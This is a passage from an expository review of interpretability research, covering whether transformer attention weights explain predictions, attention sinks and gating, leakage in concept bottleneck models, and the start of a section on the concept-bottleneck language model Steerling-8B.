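The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. To score one position against another, the head multiplies the first position's query by the second's key, number by number, and adds the results. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The head then averages the values using these weights.

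Vaswani and colleagues suggested that this design "could yield more interpretable models", and many of the attention heads in their model seemed to follow sentence structure. Later studies found heads that specialised in particular grammatical relations. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) adds that attention provides an explicit map from token to token, unlike the opaque hidden states of older networks.

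### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions. They reasoned that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Their main models were recurrent networks followed by a single attention layer, rather than transformers. Recurrent networks carry information from word to word.

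The weights correlated only weakly with the other measures, including the gradient, which is how much the output responds to a slight change in a word. The rank correlation between weights and gradients was about 0.37 on movie reviews and about 0.1 on posts about baseball and hockey, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer, both correlations rose to about 0.65.

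They then looked for alternative weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was", yet the prediction was the same. Even shuffling the weights at random typically changed that prediction by only 0.006. Predicting diabetes from hospital records was an exception. A few words strongly indicate the diagnosis, and when the model had predicted diabetes, moving weight away from those words changed its prediction.

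In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights correctly rank the importance of the hidden states entering the attention layer. They did not test how those states relate to words. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed.

Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but the decision stayed the same in the vast majority of cases. Serrano and Smith then removed items in ranked order, highest first, until the decision changed. Ranking by gradients often required fewer removals than ranking by attention. In each of the 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer, the number of texts on which gradients needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number on which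 attention did. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) later found a similar pattern, with attention matching the importance of hidden states better than that of input words.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace constructed their alternative attention weights. A network learns to compute its attention weights together with everything else, but Jain and Wallace replaced the weights separately for each text and left the rest of the network unchanged. The average movie review has 179 tokens, and therefore 179 weights to adjust, so it is no surprise that other combinations of weights can preserve a single output.

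Wiegreffe and Pinter considered a fairer alternative to be a complete model that makes nearly the same predictions on every text while using different weights. They trained such models to minimise

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how far the new model's predictions $\hat{y}_a$ are from the original's, $\hat{y}_b$. The second rewards attention weights $\alpha_a$ that differ from the original ones, $\alpha_b$, and $\lambda$ scales that reward. Training this way produced models with different weights and similar accuracy. But for a given change in predictions, the weights generally could not change as much as Jain and Wallace's method had suggested.

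Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave different sets of weights to a simple network that processed each word on its own. If the alternative weights were as good an account of the text as the original ones, they should have helped this network just as much. The table shows F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
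|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were clearly better than the alternatives on three of the four tasks, so they contain information about which words are useful. This doesn't prove that the original network relied on those words, because its attention layer received hidden states that already combined information from many words.

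Some datasets could not settle the dispute. On news articles, a model with equal attention weights scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned attention. If a model hardly needs attention, the small effect of shuffling its attention weights is uninformative.

The two sides also meant different things by "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguished a plausible explanation, which gives a reasonable account of a decision, from a faithful one, which matches the actual computation. A plausible explanation can be useful even if others exist. But Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that, given their own alternative models, anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention should be cautious, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

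*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that, with both kinds of alternative, a researcher can't tell whether very different weights are deceptive or just emphasise other good evidence without knowing which explanations are reasonable for the text. A bad review, for example, may contain several damning sentences. To make faithfulness tests fair, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires them to use only kinds of change that the model's training has covered. Shuffled weights would normally fail this condition.

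Developers can also train a model so that its attention weights mislead readers, with very little loss of accuracy.

### A large weight can contribute very little

A head's output depends on the values as well as the weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure a position's contribution by multiplying its weight by the length of its value vector, after the head's final linear step. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose a head draws on two positions:

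| Position | Weight | Value vector | Weight × vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | (0.06, 0.08) | (0.054, 0.072) | 0.09 |
| Second | 0.1 | (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 |

The second position contributes more than five times as much as the first, although its weight is only a ninth as large.

Kobayashi and colleagues found many such cases in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Earlier studies had reported that BERT's heads put surprisingly large weights on punctuation and on a marker that separates two passages. But the value vectors at these positions tend to be short, so they contribute little. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. BERT also gives common words shorter vectors, which reduces their influence, but this effect barely appears in the weights.

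Measuring contributions also recovered better word alignments from a German–English translation model. In the best layer, the error rate was 25.0%, compared with 29.8% for weights alone and 21.0% for a standard alignment program. The choice of layer mattered much more than the choice of measure, since the error rates averaged over all layers were 60.4% for contributions and 68.5% for weights.

Length is still an incomplete measure of what the model relies on. Two long contributions can point in opposite directions and cancel out, and later layers may not use what a head adds.

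### What depth adds

Each layer adds information from other tokens to every hidden state, so an attention weight in a later layer applies to a mixture of information from several tokens. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu et al., 2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to BERT's hidden states. The input token at the same position contributed a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, a different token contributed the most at 30% of positions.

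A large weight on the position of "bank" in layer 12 may therefore have more to do with the words around "bank". Brunner and colleagues could still recover the original token from 93% of the hidden states in the last layer with a simple linear method, but this does not mean that those states contain mainly that token's information.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace weights back to the input with a method called attention rollout. A transformer adds each layer's output to the hidden state that was already there, so they count half of every new state as coming from the same position and half as coming from attention:

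$$A = 0.5\,W_{\text{att}} + 0.5\,I$$

Here $W_{\text{att}}$ contains a layer's attention weights, averaged over its heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which links each position to itself. Multiplying these matrices across layers gives the total share each position receives from each input token.

Suppose a text has two words. After the first layer, rollout attributes the first position 60% to the first word and 40% to the second, and the second position 30% to the first word and 70% to the second. In the next layer, the first position puts all its attention on the second position. Going by that layer's raw weights, only the second word seems to matter. Rollout instead averages the two positions' attributions, which gives the first word $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 45\%$ and the second word 55%.

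Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should agree with "key". They measured each word's importance by blanking it out. In the last layer, the rank correlation with this measure was 0.29 for raw weights and 0.71 for rollout. The improvement was much smaller on a version of BERT trained to classify sentiment, where the correlation with gradients rose from 0.09 to 0.13.

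Rollout treats attention weights as shares of information and ignores the length of the value vectors, so it has the same problem as reading a single head's weights. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses rollout but presents it as an approximation rather than an exact record of how hidden states change.

Another problem is that in longer texts, different attention weights can produce exactly the same output, which leaves everything later in the network the same too. Brunner and colleagues proved that infinitely many sets of weights generally do this when a text has at least two more tokens than a head's value vectors have numbers (64 in BERT). For example, if three tokens have the single-number values 1, 2 and 3, weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

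The model computes only one of these sets, so its weights are well defined, but some of the differences between the sets don't affect the output. Brunner and colleagues found a way to remove the part of the weights that has no effect. In BERT's middle layers, this eliminated the large peak on the separator. The longer the text, the less the corrected weights resembled the raw ones.

Larger models also have more attention weights to read. The smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads. Llama 3.2 3B, with 3.2 billion parameters, has 28 layers of 24 heads, or 672, and the largest language models have thousands. In GPT-2 and Llama, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a 1,000-token text produces 500,500 attention weights per head. Reading them all at one per second would take more than two years for the GPT-2 model and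 almost 11 for the Llama model.

### Attention sinks

In many language models, attention heads put much of their weight on the first token, even if it only marks the start of the text. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named such tokens "attention sinks". *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B went to the first token in a typical prompt.

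One cause is the softmax function, which makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no position holds useful information. If the first token's value vector is very short, a head can put its weight there and change almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the language model Gemma 7B that draws strongly on the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise puts its weight on the first token. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token has the shortest.

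Sinks also limit how much information mixes between positions. When Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt from "greatest" to "best", other positions' hidden states changed much more if they had removed the starting marker. They predicted that deeper models and models trained on longer texts would need stronger sinks, and found this in the Llama 3.1 family and in models they trained. In the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, about 80% of heads had a strong sink, which they define as an average weight of more than 0.3 on the first token.

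As models grow, their raw attention weights therefore become less informative as well as more numerous. However, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found attention sinks in small models too. It found none in models of up to a billion parameters that used a different attention function, whose weights don't have to add up to 1.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept softmax but added a gate after it:

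$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

Here $Y$ is a head's output, $X$ contains the current hidden states and $W_\theta$ contains learned parameters. The function $\sigma$ produces gate values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the output by them entry by entry. When the gate values are close to 0, the head adds almost nothing, so it no longer has to put its attention weight on a harmless token.

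With the gate, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer it fell from 83% to 4%. The gate did not reduce accuracy. A gated model with 15 billion parameters scored 60.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 58.8% without the gate.

Removing the sinks makes attention maps less cluttered, but the maps leave out one more factor, the gate. A position with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 5 contributes 4.5 without a gate, but only 0.045 if every entry of the gate is 0.01. The most accurate version has a separate gate for every entry in a head's output, so a single number can't summarise its effect.

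### Explaining the weights themselves

Recent research mostly treats attention as one of several components that need explaining. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), for example, attributes GPT-2's attention sinks to one circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to produce a behaviour.

Another approach is to ask which features make a head draw on a position. If a researcher can write each hidden state as a sum of features, the query and key become sums too, and the score between two positions splits exactly into one term for each pair of features:

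$$q \cdot k = \sum_a \sum_b q_a \cdot k_b$$

Here $q_a$ is the part of the query that comes from feature $a$, and $k_b$ is the part of the key that comes from feature $b$. Suppose the pair "a name should come next" and "this is a person's name" contributes 5 to an attention score of 6. That explains why the head draws on the name, which the attention weight alone doesn't explain. The value vector still determines what information the head passes on. Finding and naming the features also requires a separate post-hoc method, partly because networks can store more features than they have dimensions.

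Researchers also intervene on attention directly. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) extends the 2019 dispute from classifiers to language models that generate text. It first confirms that an intervention has moved 16% to 24% of the attention, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that tell a model not to use a particular word, and its results show how little average attention weights may reveal. Where the model was most inclined to use the word, the average weight on that word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it avoided it. The weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. Nobody could have predicted from these averages which attempts would fail, though averaging over many heads could hide a difference in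 a few important ones.

To find out which parts of a prompt matter, researchers often delete text instead. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) ranks sentences by their estimated influence on models with up to eight billion parameters. It tests the ranking by removing the highest-ranked sentences and measuring how much less likely the original output becomes. Serrano and Smith used a similar test in 2019, but they removed hidden states from the middle of the network rather than text from the input.

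### What the weights are still useful for

Attention weights can suggest what to test. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) recommends extreme care in drawing conclusions from them, but notes that they can help diagnose a model that focuses on the wrong part of its input, if someone knows which part is right. If a classifier of hospital notes puts most of its attention weight on the letterhead, a developer has good reason to remove the letterhead and see whether the predictions change. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* recommends using the weights to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses, for instance by disabling the relevant attention head.

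The weights are more reliable in shallow models that mix little information between tokens before the attention layer. They can also help align words in translations, especially when combined with the lengths of the value vectors.

Only attention weights that the design fixes at zero support a firm conclusion without further tests. In a transformer that generates text, a mask sets every head's weight on later positions to exactly zero, so a later word cannot have influenced an earlier hidden state. A learned weight close to zero is much weaker evidence, because the same information may reach that position through another head or an earlier layer.

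## Do concept bottlenecks still mean what their labels say when tasks get harder?

The quantities inside a deep network have no labels, so a reader cannot learn what the network has detected from a short last layer or a map of attention weights. Designers of concept bottleneck models try to add labels by training one layer to hold concepts that people have chosen, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak" for photographs of birds. The rest of the network predicts the species from those concepts alone.

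Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea with a simple recipe. They resize one layer of an ordinary network so that it has one unit per concept, and penalize each unit for differing from a human label. One part of the network, $g$, then turns an image $x$ into concepts, and another part, $f$, turns the concepts into a prediction, $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The two parts can learn separately, one after the other, or together. In joint training, the network minimises

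$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{concept error}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how closely the units must follow their labels.

Koh and colleagues tested concept bottlenecks on two tasks. They graded arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. They also identified birds from 200 species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes.

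| Training | What $f$ learns from | Error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | Predictions of a finished $g$ | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | Predictions of $g$, while $g$ is still learning | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy on the X-rays, and reduced it by a few points on the birds. It improved accuracy when backgrounds were misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network then misidentified 63% of the birds, compared with 48% for the joint bottleneck.

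Concept bottleneck models are attractive mainly because a person can correct their concepts. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact in the image, she can change the bone spur value and the model recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in arthritis grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections helped most with independent training, because $f$ had learned from true concept values. But when a joint model gave too little weight to the concepts, correcting them made its predictions slightly worse.

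Koh and colleagues point out that their bird results are optimistic. Their simulated expert never makes a mistake, and they gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote because the original labels were noisy.

### How a concept can carry more than its name

Suppose a network has to tell apart two species that both have black wings. The concept "black wings" is true of every bird, so it shouldn't help. But the network outputs 0.90 for every bird of species A and 0.80 for every bird of species B, perhaps because the wings of species A are glossier. A threshold at 0.85 then separates the two species perfectly. Rounding both values to "yes" reduces accuracy to chance.

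Leakage occurs when a concept's value carries information that isn't part of what its label means. A reader would see "black wings" as the reason for the prediction, when the real reason is something else. Bottlenecks that pass on probabilities or scores are called "soft", and those that pass on only yes or no are called "hard".

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) looked for leakage by training knee X-ray models with a single concept each. For one of the ten concepts, a model given the true value had an error of 0.80, and an independently trained bottleneck with only that concept had an error of 0.79. A jointly trained bottleneck with the same single concept had an error of 0.44, close to the 0.42 that joint training reached with all ten, so its one unit must have carried much of the information the other nine were supposed to add.

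Margeloiu and colleagues also used post-hoc methods to see which parts of a photograph affected the prediction of each concept. For "wing pattern", the methods highlighted the whole bird, even with independent training. This evidence is weaker, because these methods may not work well on concept bottleneck models.

Separate training doesn't reliably prevent leakage either. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", in images of handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. A second network had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's probabilities for the two concepts. Both concepts were false for every image, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69%. The probability of being a 4 depends on how much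 a digit looks like a 4, so it contains some information about which digit it is.

Missing concepts make the problem worse. In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three unrelated facts were true, but the bottleneck had units for only two of them. Knowing those two facts is enough to rank a "yes" case above a "no" case 87.5% of the time. The jointly trained bottleneck did so 99.9% of the time, so its two units also encoded information about the third fact. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing fact did not solve this, because the unit did not consistently learn that fact.

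Rounding concept scores to yes or no is the obvious remedy, but it does not always work. On artificial data with useless concepts, *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) found that soft bottlenecks were still highly accurate, while rounding reduced accuracy to about 50%. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a good deal about simple images. Ten such concepts can distinguish up to 1,024 groups of images, whatever the concepts are called.

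### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, introduced two scores for leakage. The concepts-task score measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the true concept does. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, compute it for each concept as

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

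Here $\hat{c}_i$ is the predicted concept, $c_i$ is the true one and $y$ is the answer. $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ is how much knowing the concept reduces that uncertainty. In the black-wings example, with equal numbers of both species, $H(y)$ is one bit. Knowing the true concept removes none of this uncertainty and knowing the predicted concept removes all of it, so the score is 1, the maximum. The interconcept score similarly measures how much more information two predicted concepts share than their true values do.

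A model can get a low concepts-task score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.052 for a standard bottleneck and 0.002 for another design, which scored so low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. The score also measures each concept separately, so it can miss information that only a combination of concepts reveals.

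A more direct check is to compare a model's accuracy with what its concepts could support. Alshami and colleagues did this on three image collections:

| Images | Hard bottlenecks | Soft bottlenecks | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Objects (Pascal-Part) | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| Objects (PartImageNet) | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and many classes share parts. A model given the true yes-or-no concept values is right only about 12% of the time. The hard bottlenecks came close to that figure, but the soft ones exceeded it by about 60 points while identifying at least 98% of the concepts correctly, so most of their accuracy came from information that the concept names don't cover. On the bird data, where the concepts are nearly enough to identify the species, the same designs appear not to have this problem.

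Rounding concept values in a hard bottleneck limits the information they can pass on, but it doesn't ensure that the network detects the attribute each concept names. Alshami and colleagues tested the bird models on artificial images in which one attribute of a species had been swapped for another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which is worse than chance, and hard bottlenecks did no better than soft ones. Most of the models had identified about 95% of attributes correctly in ordinary photographs. They had probably memorised the usual set of attributes for each species, which would be easy when every bird of a species has the same labels.

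### ImageNet without human labels

Labelling every photograph with dozens of concepts is expensive, especially for a dataset like ImageNet with 1,000 classes, so researchers began to automate the work. "Post-hoc" concept bottlenecks start from a trained network and find directions in its hidden states that correspond to concepts. Despite the name, these concepts are part of the new model's computation, not an explanation added afterwards.

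*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) built concept bottlenecks without human concept labels. GPT-3, a language model, lists attributes for each class, and a program filters the list. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, rates every training image on every attribute. A new layer learns to reproduce these ratings from the features of an existing image network, and a sparse linear layer predicts the class from the new layer's outputs.

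*Language in a Bottle* (2022) introduced a similar method, LaBo, which uses far more concepts. Some describe visible features, such as "black-and-white striped fur" for a badger, but one of the top three concepts for a water buffalo is that it is the heaviest living species of bovid, which a photograph can't show. The paper judged most of LaBo's concepts to be coherent and factual, but found that CLIP had more trouble recognising the more specific ones.

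Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, compare the published accuracies of both methods with those of their own, CBM-Suite:

| Method | Birds | CIFAR-100 | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free | 74.3% | 65.1% | 43.7% | 72.0% |
| LaBo | 81.0% | 86.8% | – | 84.0% |
| CBM-Suite | 86.7% | 92.5% | 54.6% | 81.6% |

The table shows that a bottleneck can be accurate on ImageNet, but not which concept layer is best, because the methods use different image networks. LaBo needs up to 10,000 concepts to reach that accuracy, and the 2025 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* notes that this makes its decisions difficult to explain.

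*Discover-then-Name* (2024) reverses the order by first finding recurring patterns in CLIP's representations of images, then giving each pattern the name whose CLIP representation is closest. With the same image features, it was almost always more accurate than the label-free method and LaBo. But as with the nodes of neural-backed trees, the names are assigned afterwards, and people still have to test whether they fit.

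### Roman law as a guide to photographs

If a model depends on its concepts, replacing them with irrelevant ones should make it much less accurate. Tapli and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet classes by replacing the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs" and with words from a Wikipedia article on Roman law. A label-free concept bottleneck was still more than 85% accurate.

The reason is simple algebra. The image network describes a photograph by a list of features $z$. The concept layer multiplies it by one table of weights, $W_c$, and the final layer multiplies the result by another, $W_f$:

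$$\hat{y} = W_f (W_c z) = (W_f W_c) z = W z$$

Two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one, so the model can do whatever a linear classifier on the original features can. Suppose there are two features, $u$ and $v$, and only $u$ matters. If "striped" is $u + v$ and "furry" is $u - v$, the final layer recovers $u$ by averaging the two. If "yeoxs" is $2u + v$ and "jurisprudentes" is $u + v$, it recovers $u$ by subtracting the second from the first. The names make no difference as long as there are enough different concepts. Tapli and colleagues used 2,500 random strings, more than the 2,048 features of their image network.

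Tapli and colleagues add a simple non-linearity to the part that computes the concepts, so that the two steps no longer merge. With this change, using irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points, from 85.5% to roughly 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. The model is therefore more sensitive to the choice of concepts, but irrelevant ones still carry a lot of information. They also train the final layer to imitate an ordinary classifier, which raised accuracy by about three points. They say that such models still need testing for leakage.

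They also propose a check before training. For each image, they take the 100 highest-scoring concepts and calculate the entropy of the scores, which measures how evenly they are spread. An even spread gives 4.61, and lower values mean that a few concepts stand out. On the ImageNet classes, relevant concepts averaged 3.66 and Roman law concepts 4.50. On birds, the gap was much smaller, with 4.31 for the attributes people chose and 4.49 for Roman law concepts. The model that produced these scores may not distinguish well between details of plumage.

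In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) kept the concepts but shuffled their scores among the training images, so that a picture of a trout might get the scores of a tractor. After retraining on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a hard bottleneck was right 1% of the time, no better than guessing. The label-free model was right 65.3% of the time, about the same as with its real scores. To run the test, Park had to turn off a filter in the label-free method that would have rejected every shuffled concept. The filter is therefore a useful safeguard, but the model's accuracy does not show whether its concepts are right.

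Fifty corrections raised the hard bottleneck's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 62.0% to 64.0% but lowered the label-free model's from 64.8% to 61.2%. Part of the drop may come from how Park made the corrections. Label-free concepts have scores rather than yes-or-no values, so Park had to substitute an average score from the training images.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 papers on concept bottlenecks, including two from 2020 and 50 from 2025. They point out that the design assumes the concepts contain everything in the image that matters for the answer. If a list of animal concepts leaves out scales, for example, a strict bottleneck may be unable to recognise reptiles.

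A model can get more out of a limited list of concepts by using the relations between them. In Park's own model, the concepts stay yes-or-no, but the model learns which ones tend to occur together. If a user confirms that a bird has a black crown, the model raises the probability of a black throat. Learning these relations raised accuracy on birds to 72.4%, from 67.3% for an ordinary hard bottleneck, but it can't supply information that none of the concepts contain.

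Many designers therefore let extra information through on purpose. Concept embedding models represent each concept with a long list of numbers instead of a single number. A user corrects a concept by replacing its "absent" list with its "present" list, or the reverse. Both lists can also contain other details of the image. Other designs add a residual channel, a set of unlabelled values that goes to the final layer alongside the concepts.

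Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured what this gains. They compared models with full lists of concepts and with most of the concepts removed:

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Same animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Concept embeddings | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
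| Their residual model | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Linear model with true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

The choice of design hardly affects accuracy when the concept list is full. When the list is short, the hard bottleneck loses more than 20 points, and the other two designs lose far less. On the animal task with nine concepts, those two designs are about 15 points more accurate than a linear model given the correct value of every concept, so they must be using information beyond the concepts.

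The extra information can make corrections useless. Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel might carry its own version of a concept, so that nobody could change that concept cleanly. Marcou and colleagues saw this happen in a model with 500 residual values and no special training for corrections. It predicted the 22 bird concepts about as well as the other versions did, but correcting more and more of them barely changed its accuracy.

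### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, and people will not use a model that is much less accurate than the alternatives. Like a leaky model, a strict bottleneck with an incomplete list can't fully explain the right answer, so on this view it loses accuracy without offering a more complete explanation.

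Espinosa Zarlenga defines leakage as "benign" if the extra information covers what the concepts miss and the information about each concept sits in the part of the model that a correction changes. To encourage this, training adds a penalty for wrong predictions made after every concept has been set to its true value. This teaches the model to use corrected concepts together with the extra information.

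Espinosa Zarlenga tested the penalty on a bird model with 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled values. The model was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a strict bottleneck, and corrections raised its accuracy further. The two models also seemed to use the concepts in similar ways. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for a species were the same in both, about as many as in two training runs of the strict model. Without the penalty, only two were the same.

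That comparison leaves out the other 517 weights for each species. Each may be small, but together they probably account for much of the 26-point gain in accuracy, and a reader can't tell what they represent. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck did better with shuffled backgrounds because its predictions had to pass through the concepts. A residual channel could weaken that protection against shortcuts, such as recognising a bird by its background, though Espinosa Zarlenga sets shortcuts aside as a problem that all deep networks share.

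*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) proves that even when leakage meets both conditions, correcting a concept can do unlimited harm if the residual stays unchanged. To illustrate, suppose the right answer is $C + 10U$, where $C$ is a named concept, $U$ is an unnamed fact, and both are 0 or 1. The residual stores 1 if $U$ differs from the predicted value of $C$ and 0 if they match, and the model works out $U$ from the residual and that prediction.

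Now let $C$ and $U$ both be 1, so that the right answer is 11, and suppose the model wrongly predicts that the concept is 0. The residual is 1, so the model correctly computes $U$ as 1 and answers 10. A user then corrects the concept to 1. The residual still indicates a difference, so the model now computes $U$ as 0 and changes its answer to 1. The true correction has increased the error from 1 to 10, and replacing the 10 in the formula with a larger number would increase it further. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that benign leakage alone cannot guarantee useful corrections, because they also depend on how the final layer uses the information.

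Marcou and colleagues' model is designed to update the residual as well. It learns how each residual value tends to vary with each concept. With one concept and one residual value, a correction changes the residual by

$$\text{change in residual} = \frac{\text{covariance of the two}}{\text{variance of the concept}} \times \text{change in concept}$$

If the covariance is 0.6 and the variance 1.2, raising the concept's score by 2 raises the residual by 1. Marcou and colleagues combined this with a penalty like Espinosa Zarlenga's. On the bird data with 22 concepts, correcting all of them raised accuracy from 68.2% to over 90%, and corrections still worked with 500 residual values. The covariances show which residual values respond to which concepts, but not what those values represent, which Marcou and colleagues leave to future work.

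## Can a large language model be made transparent with a concept layer?

A concept bottleneck language model bases its predictions of text on named concepts, as other concept bottlenecks do for images. Text is harder because a general language model has to predict any word on any subject, and no short list of concepts covers every subject. Earlier designs handled narrower tasks. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Chung-En Sun and colleagues used ChatGPT in 2025 to define concepts for particular datasets, such as world news, sport, business and technology for a collection of news articles.

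That paper, which the company Guide Labs published in August 2026, describes a much larger attempt. Its model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. It is a diffusion language model, which means it learns to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. It writes one block of 64 tokens at a time and can fill the positions within a block in any order. The concept layer sits between the transformer's last layer and the final step, which scores every possible token.

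### A library of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts broad enough for a general language model, so it built one, called Atlas. Guide Labs divided 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, into 44 million short passages. The language model Mistral Small 3.1 described each passage with free-form tags, producing about 14 million different ones. A clustering program grouped tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", and Mistral gave each coherent group a name and a one-sentence description. Guide Labs then merged near-duplicates.

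About 38% of the concepts belong to science, 15% to technology and 8% to medicine. A smaller model learned to assign them to new passages and labelled all 11 billion passages of the training text. The labels fit the passages fairly loosely. Mistral rated their relevance on passages held back for testing at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means weakly related and 3 means moderately present.

A language model can give a convincing name to a meaningless group of words, so Guide Labs also tested the library with people. For each of 100 concepts, it listed the words with the highest lift:

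$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}$$

Here $P(w \mid c)$ is how common the word $w$ is in passages labelled with concept $c$, and $P(w)$ is how common it is overall. A word that makes up 0.2% of the words in those passages and 0.01% of all words has a lift of 20.

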